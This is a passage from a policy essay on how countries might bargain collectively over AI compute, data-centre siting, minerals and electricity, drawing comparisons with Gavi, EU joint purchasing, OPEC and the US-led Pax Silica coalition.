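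Countries that offer sites for data centres, and many that sell ore, have the most to gain from a bloc because they are mostly interchangeable. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan control different steps of chip-making, and a chip company needs all of them, so in this model each should already do well by itself. But the Netherlands gave in to American pressure and stopped ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest chips, from selling its most advanced equipment to China. It did so partly because Washington can make threats the model leaves out, such as cutting off American components. Liu's case for small coalitions fits these three countries better if the purpose is to share the losses from American or Chinese retaliation rather than to get a higher price.

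Blocs break when the company can pay one member to leave. Suppose one country's sites alone are worth 40 to the company. The company offers that country 15, more than the 12.5 the country would get in the bloc. The other three together now add only 60, so they get 30, or 10 each. The company pays 45 in total instead of 50. If the other three then bargain separately, they get 5 each.

New entrants can weaken the bloc just as much without any side deal. If a fifth country offers sites worth 60, the original four add only 40 as a bloc, and each gets 5 again. Johor became such an alternative when Singapore stopped approving data centres.

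### Sharing computing centres

Countries that want compute can share the cost of a data centre. Suppose four countries each need 400 chips on an ordinary day and 1,000 on a busy one. Four separate centres would need 4,000 chips. If the busy days never coincide, one shared centre would need only 1,000 + 3 × 400 = 2,200. Real savings would be smaller, because separate centres could postpone some work to quieter days and so need fewer chips.

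Europe has gone furthest in pooling compute between countries. EuroHPC, a joint programme that the EU and other European countries set up in 2018, pays part of the cost of supercomputers and gets a matching share of their time for researchers in the member countries. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly 0.1% of the world's stock at the end of that year.

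Other regions have mostly announced plans. African governments and companies met in Kigali in April 2025 and proposed a $60 billion fund for AI, including infrastructure. Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data-centre company, announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa first and then expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. In Latin America, institutions in many countries contributed to Latam-GPT, a shared language model led from Chile. Its developers relied on Amazon's cloud and planned to move to a supercomputer in northern Chile. South-East Asia has made more progress with sharing electricity. Singapore has imported hydropower from Laos through Thailand and Malaysia since 2022, initially up to 100 MW.

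Two countries can also trade electricity for investment. France and the United Arab Emirates agreed in February 2025 on a 1 GW AI data centre in France, with joint investment of up to $50 billion, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*. In return for investing, the Emirates would get computing on a low-carbon grid. The site, if it opens, would draw about as much power as the largest AI data centre today.

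### Buying together

Steibel proposes a "Gavi for AI". Gavi, founded in 2000, pools money from governments and foundations to buy vaccines for poorer countries. Steibel says it accounts for more than a third of the vaccines bought worldwide each year. In the AI version, one group would manage the money, another would decide what to buy, and a third would decide how to share it. Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian official on the same panel, thought countries would have more negotiating power together than individually.

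The sums committed so far are tiny. Canada's development research agency committed $10 million to a compute network with Britain, which would buy about 310 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's cost per unit. Even $1 billion would buy only about 31,000, when four American companies were spending more than $2 billion a day. A small buyer in a sold-out market can't expect much of a discount.

Vaccines also have a natural stopping point that compute lacks. A child needs a fixed number of doses, so Gavi can tell when it has bought enough. The EU bought Covid-19 vaccines jointly without a clear limit, and by the end of 2021 the European Commission had signed contracts for up to 4.6 billion doses, about ten for each resident. Negotiating for 27 countries seems to have lowered the price, since a leaked price list put Pfizer's vaccine at €12 a dose, compared with $19.50 in the first American contract.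 But deliveries started more slowly than in Britain, and Hungary bought Russian and Chinese vaccines separately. Member states later threw away more than 200 million doses. Buyers who fear a shortage tend to order too much, and a compute fund whose members fear falling behind would probably do the same.

The EU's joint gas purchasing, which began in 2023, was looser. The Commission collected companies' orders and matched them with sellers, but the companies negotiated their own contracts in private. It is therefore hard to tell whether any of them paid less. A compute fund that only matched buyers with sellers would have the same weakness.

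### Common conditions for data centres

Countries that host data centres could agree on minimum terms for developers. These might include new clean power for each site, limits on water use in dry areas and a minimum tax rate. If Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia had set the same terms, a developer would have had to build outside all three countries to avoid them.

Host countries in a region can raise a developer's costs until moving elsewhere becomes cheaper. If a site outside the region would cost the developer 8% more, the hosts can together charge up to 8% extra before it leaves. Hosts that compete with one another charge much less, and often pay the developer through tax breaks.

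The global minimum tax is a mixed precedent. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% in each country where they earn profits. After the United States threatened retaliation in 2025, the other countries exempted American multinationals from important parts of the system but kept the right to collect the minimum on profits earned within their own borders. A minimum tax on data centres would therefore hold up best if each host country collected it on its own territory.

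### Minerals in exchange for compute

Iza Camarillo, a trade and labour lawyer, compares mineral exporters to workers who negotiate one by one. Her 2026 essay *Collective Bargaining in International Economic Law*, published by the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment, examines agreements that richer countries seek in order to secure their mineral supply. These agreements may discourage the producer from restricting exports or requiring companies to process ore locally, the policies it would need to earn more from its minerals. Investment treaties make the terms hard to undo, because a company can take a government to arbitration when the rules change. In one such case, a tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay about $6 billion after the country refused a mining permit.

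Camarillo explains why countries still sign separately. The buyer offers each country a separate package of project finance, infrastructure and purchase commitments, often in return for quick approval. Accepting is rational for each country even if all of them would do better by bargaining together. Countries also have different development plans, budgets and alliances, and many regional organisations lack the staff and powers to enforce a common position.

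Her two examples of success are the resistance of poorer countries in the Doha round of world trade talks and the regional coordination over the proposed Free Trade Area of the Americas. Both negotiations failed, so they show that a bloc can stop a deal it dislikes, which is easier than getting a better one. For countries that mainly want to limit what others take from them, the power to block may be enough.

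Payment in compute would avoid some of the problems of cash, since a data centre is harder for a corrupt official to steal. But the amounts would be small. A country that took a tenth of $1 billion in yearly mineral exports as computing hardware would get about 3,100 H100-equivalents a year at Colossus 2's cost. The hardware would lose most of its value within about five years, and the ore would be permanently gone. Carayannis and colleagues report strong interest in testing the assumption that swapping resources for technology is inherently beneficial.

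A similar bargain in the Democratic Republic of Congo went badly. In 2008 Chinese companies promised $3 billion of infrastructure in return for copper and cobalt. Congo's state auditors found in 2023 that the companies had spent only about $820 million, and the government renegotiated the deal the following year. A minerals-for-compute agreement would need published prices for both the minerals and the compute, a delivery schedule, and a guarantee that the compute supplier could not cut off access during a dispute.

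Congo could act alone because it mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, though most cobalt goes into batteries rather than chips. It halted exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price more than doubled. Indonesia, the second-largest producer, can sell more when prices are high. If the two countries bargained together, they would have a much stronger position than either has now.

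### What happened with oil?

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares today's contracts for "sovereign AI" with the concessions that gave American and British companies control of Middle Eastern oil. The oil companies spoke of partnership and national progress, much as Nvidia does now. Royalty formulas were so technical that they hid political questions about who should profit. Governments later took over the oil but often still depended on foreign engineers, because local staff had learned to operate particular machines but not to design them.

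Yew and colleagues see the same risk in Nvidia's training programmes, which teach people to use the company's own tools. Businesses that use some of Nvidia's AI software in production need a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip a year. Over five years that comes to $22,500, about 70% of the capital cost per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2. Yew and colleagues suggest that governments measure how much transferable skill a project leaves behind.

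The comparison has limits, as they acknowledge. Oil companies needed something found only in certain places, whereas AI companies sell something that can in principle be produced anywhere. Bargaining power may also shift differently over time. The economist Raymond Vernon observed that a host government gains leverage once a company has invested in a mine or oilfield it cannot move. A data centre's buildings cannot move either, but the owner has to buy new chips every few years and can put them somewhere else. Lipstein and Kneese also think protests can hold up a mine more easily than a data centre.

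Five countries founded OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, in 1960. In 1973 and 1974 some members cut production and stopped selling to certain countries, and the oil price roughly quadrupled. High prices also led rivals to open new fields in the North Sea and Alaska, and led importers to use less oil. OPEC produced about half of the world's oil in the early 1970s and less than 30% by 1985. World oil use fell about 10% between 1979 and 1983, partly because of a recession. The exporters had no environmental aim, but their quotas reduced consumption because each member earned more by selling less.

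Quotas are hard to keep when a member thinks it could do better alone. The United Arab Emirates left OPEC on 1 May 2026 after 59 years. In September it pumped 470,000 barrels a day above its old quota, according to OPEC figures in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC*. The Emirates' state oil company disputes the data. One analyst thought leaving had clearly helped, while another gave more credit to the country's willingness to take risks during the Iran war.

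Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) reported that the wider alliance, OPEC+, could still act three months after the UAE withdrew. In November, however, Iraq threatened to suspend its membership or leave. OPEC+ bases quotas partly on how much each country could produce, and Iraq wanted its capacity set above the preliminary estimate of 4.9 million barrels a day. UA.NEWS's *Iraq has threatened to withdraw from the OPEC oil cartel* reports that the members could not agree on targets for 2027 and kept their existing ones for at least the first quarter.

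Iraq's complaint is a warning for any bloc that wants to share out limited compute. If a country's share depends on its capacity, every member has a reason to build more before the next count. Basing shares on population or need would remove that reason, though rich members with many data centres would resist it.

Oil producers also had an advantage that mineral producers lack. A halt in oil exports leaves drivers short of fuel within weeks, whereas a halt in mineral exports affects only the production of new chips. Minerals are also a small part of the price of an AI chip. If they made up 1% of the cost, doubling their price would make the chip only 1% more expensive. A minerals bloc could therefore earn more money or interrupt supply, but raising prices would do little to slow the growth of compute.

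### Pax Silica

The United States has organised the largest coalition around these resources, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and computing among countries that Washington trusts. In *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, Kertai (2026) reports that seven countries signed the founding declaration in December 2025 and that there were 25 signatories by August 2026. By then, 35 countries had signed a separate statement on access to AI. On 25 June, the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that the EU had joined, and described the step as a contribution to Europe's own technological sovereignty.

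In San Francisco on 15 November, the United States and nine other participants signed a second text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and proposed five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and the adoption of AI. The text does not mention emissions, water or any ceiling on computing.

The Elcano Royal Institute calls the original declaration non-binding and thinks it sorts countries into allies, which help build the supply chain and get priority in a crisis, and clients, which can buy chips on terms that Washington sets. Elcano also notes that the United States prefers to deal with European countries separately, and that having 27 national industrial policies weakens Europe's bargaining position. Elcano wrote this before the EU signed.

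In the example's terms, Pax Silica is a club run by the company, not by the four countries. Its members coordinate with Washington, but the San Francisco text does not commit them to a common position towards the United States. They can still gain a lot, including investment and a better chance of getting scarce chips. A country that fears Chinese pressure may reasonably consider that a good bargain.

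In April 2026, Washington announced the Philippines' inclusion in Pax Silica and a planned economic zone of 16.2 square kilometres in Tarlac province, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Manila expects to sign the framework agreement before the end of the year. Opponents include the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg, and critics say the development could displace farming and fishing communities, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). If neighbouring countries had agreed on minimum terms for such zones, Manila could have cited them in the negotiations.

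Just Security proposes a different model, the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 crisis. Members hold emergency oil reserves and act together when supplies fail. No similar agreements exist yet for AI. A reserve of idle chips would be wasteful, because chips lose value quickly even when unused. Members could instead promise to interrupt less important computing if a supplier cut one of them off. Some supporters of sufficiency already want this kind of priority rule.

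### The case for openness

Many experts think countries would do better to stay open to foreign suppliers. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude that almost no country can control every layer of AI, and that trying to could leave public investment duplicated or unused. They recommend "managed interdependence", which means identifying where a country depends on others, using several suppliers and making it easy to switch. Brookings and CEPS, the think tanks behind the report, receive money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, though they state that donors do not influence their findings.

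*Build AI, Don't Block Access*, a brief ICLE wrote before the European Commission adopted its technology sovereignty package in 2026, argues that excluding American providers would hurt European buyers more than the providers. Large AI companies have already booked much of the best capacity for years ahead, so European buyers have to accept the market price. In one ranking of companies that rent out AI chips, only three with headquarters in the EU reached the top three tiers. Excluding foreign companies would not guarantee legal independence either, since a Canadian court ordered the French provider OVH to produce data it held in Europe. ICLE would rather see faster permits, more electricity and pooled demand.

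Openness has an environmental advantage too. A global cloud company can keep its chips busy with work from many countries, which saves hardware as a shared regional centre does. It can also run the work where electricity is clean.

Openness relies on the supplier's goodwill, and American export controls show that a government will restrict supply when it sees a reason. Switching suppliers is also hard when the main alternatives are all American. But openness is compatible with collective bargaining. Pooled demand, common technical standards and guarantees against a sudden cut-off would help countries that buy from abroad, without requiring them to build their own data centres.

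### Would pooling add compute or limit it?

A bloc that bargains for more compute may become another competitor. In the example of the shared centre, suppose only two of the four countries could have afforded their own. Those two would buy 2,000 chips without pooling, while all four would share 2,200 if they pooled. Pooling would raise total compute by 10% and double the number of countries with access. This is a good result if sufficiency means having enough, but not if it means reducing compute. The amounts can be modest. Guaranteeing each of Africa's 1.5 billion people at least 30 kilowatt-hours of data-centre electricity a year would take 45 TWh, less than 5% of what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030.

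Richer regions have a weaker case for adding shared capacity. Europe already rents plenty of computing, and its gigafactories would add to that. To make such a project serve sufficiency, the members could agree that each new shared chip replaces national or rented capacity. They could also cap the region's data-centre electricity and divide the allowance among themselves by population or need, so that nobody gains from building early.

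The form of payment also affects whether host countries gain from limiting compute. Suppose developers would build 1,000 MW in a region if the hosts charged nothing, and 100 MW less for every extra $100,000 a year per megawatt. Hosts that compete with one another push the charge towards zero and get the full 1,000 MW. Hosts that act together earn most by selling permits for 500 MW at $500,000 a year per megawatt, which brings in $250 million a year. The bloc earns more by limiting construction, as oil exporters do by limiting output. If it took a low fixed fee for each site, or a share of the computing, it would gain from every additional data centre and would probably lobby for more.

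Part of the missing 500 MW would go to other regions, so the bloc would have to be large or its power hard to replace. Turbines and grid connections are scarce now, so this is a good time to set such terms. Once manufacturers catch up, developers who dislike one region's conditions will find power elsewhere more easily.
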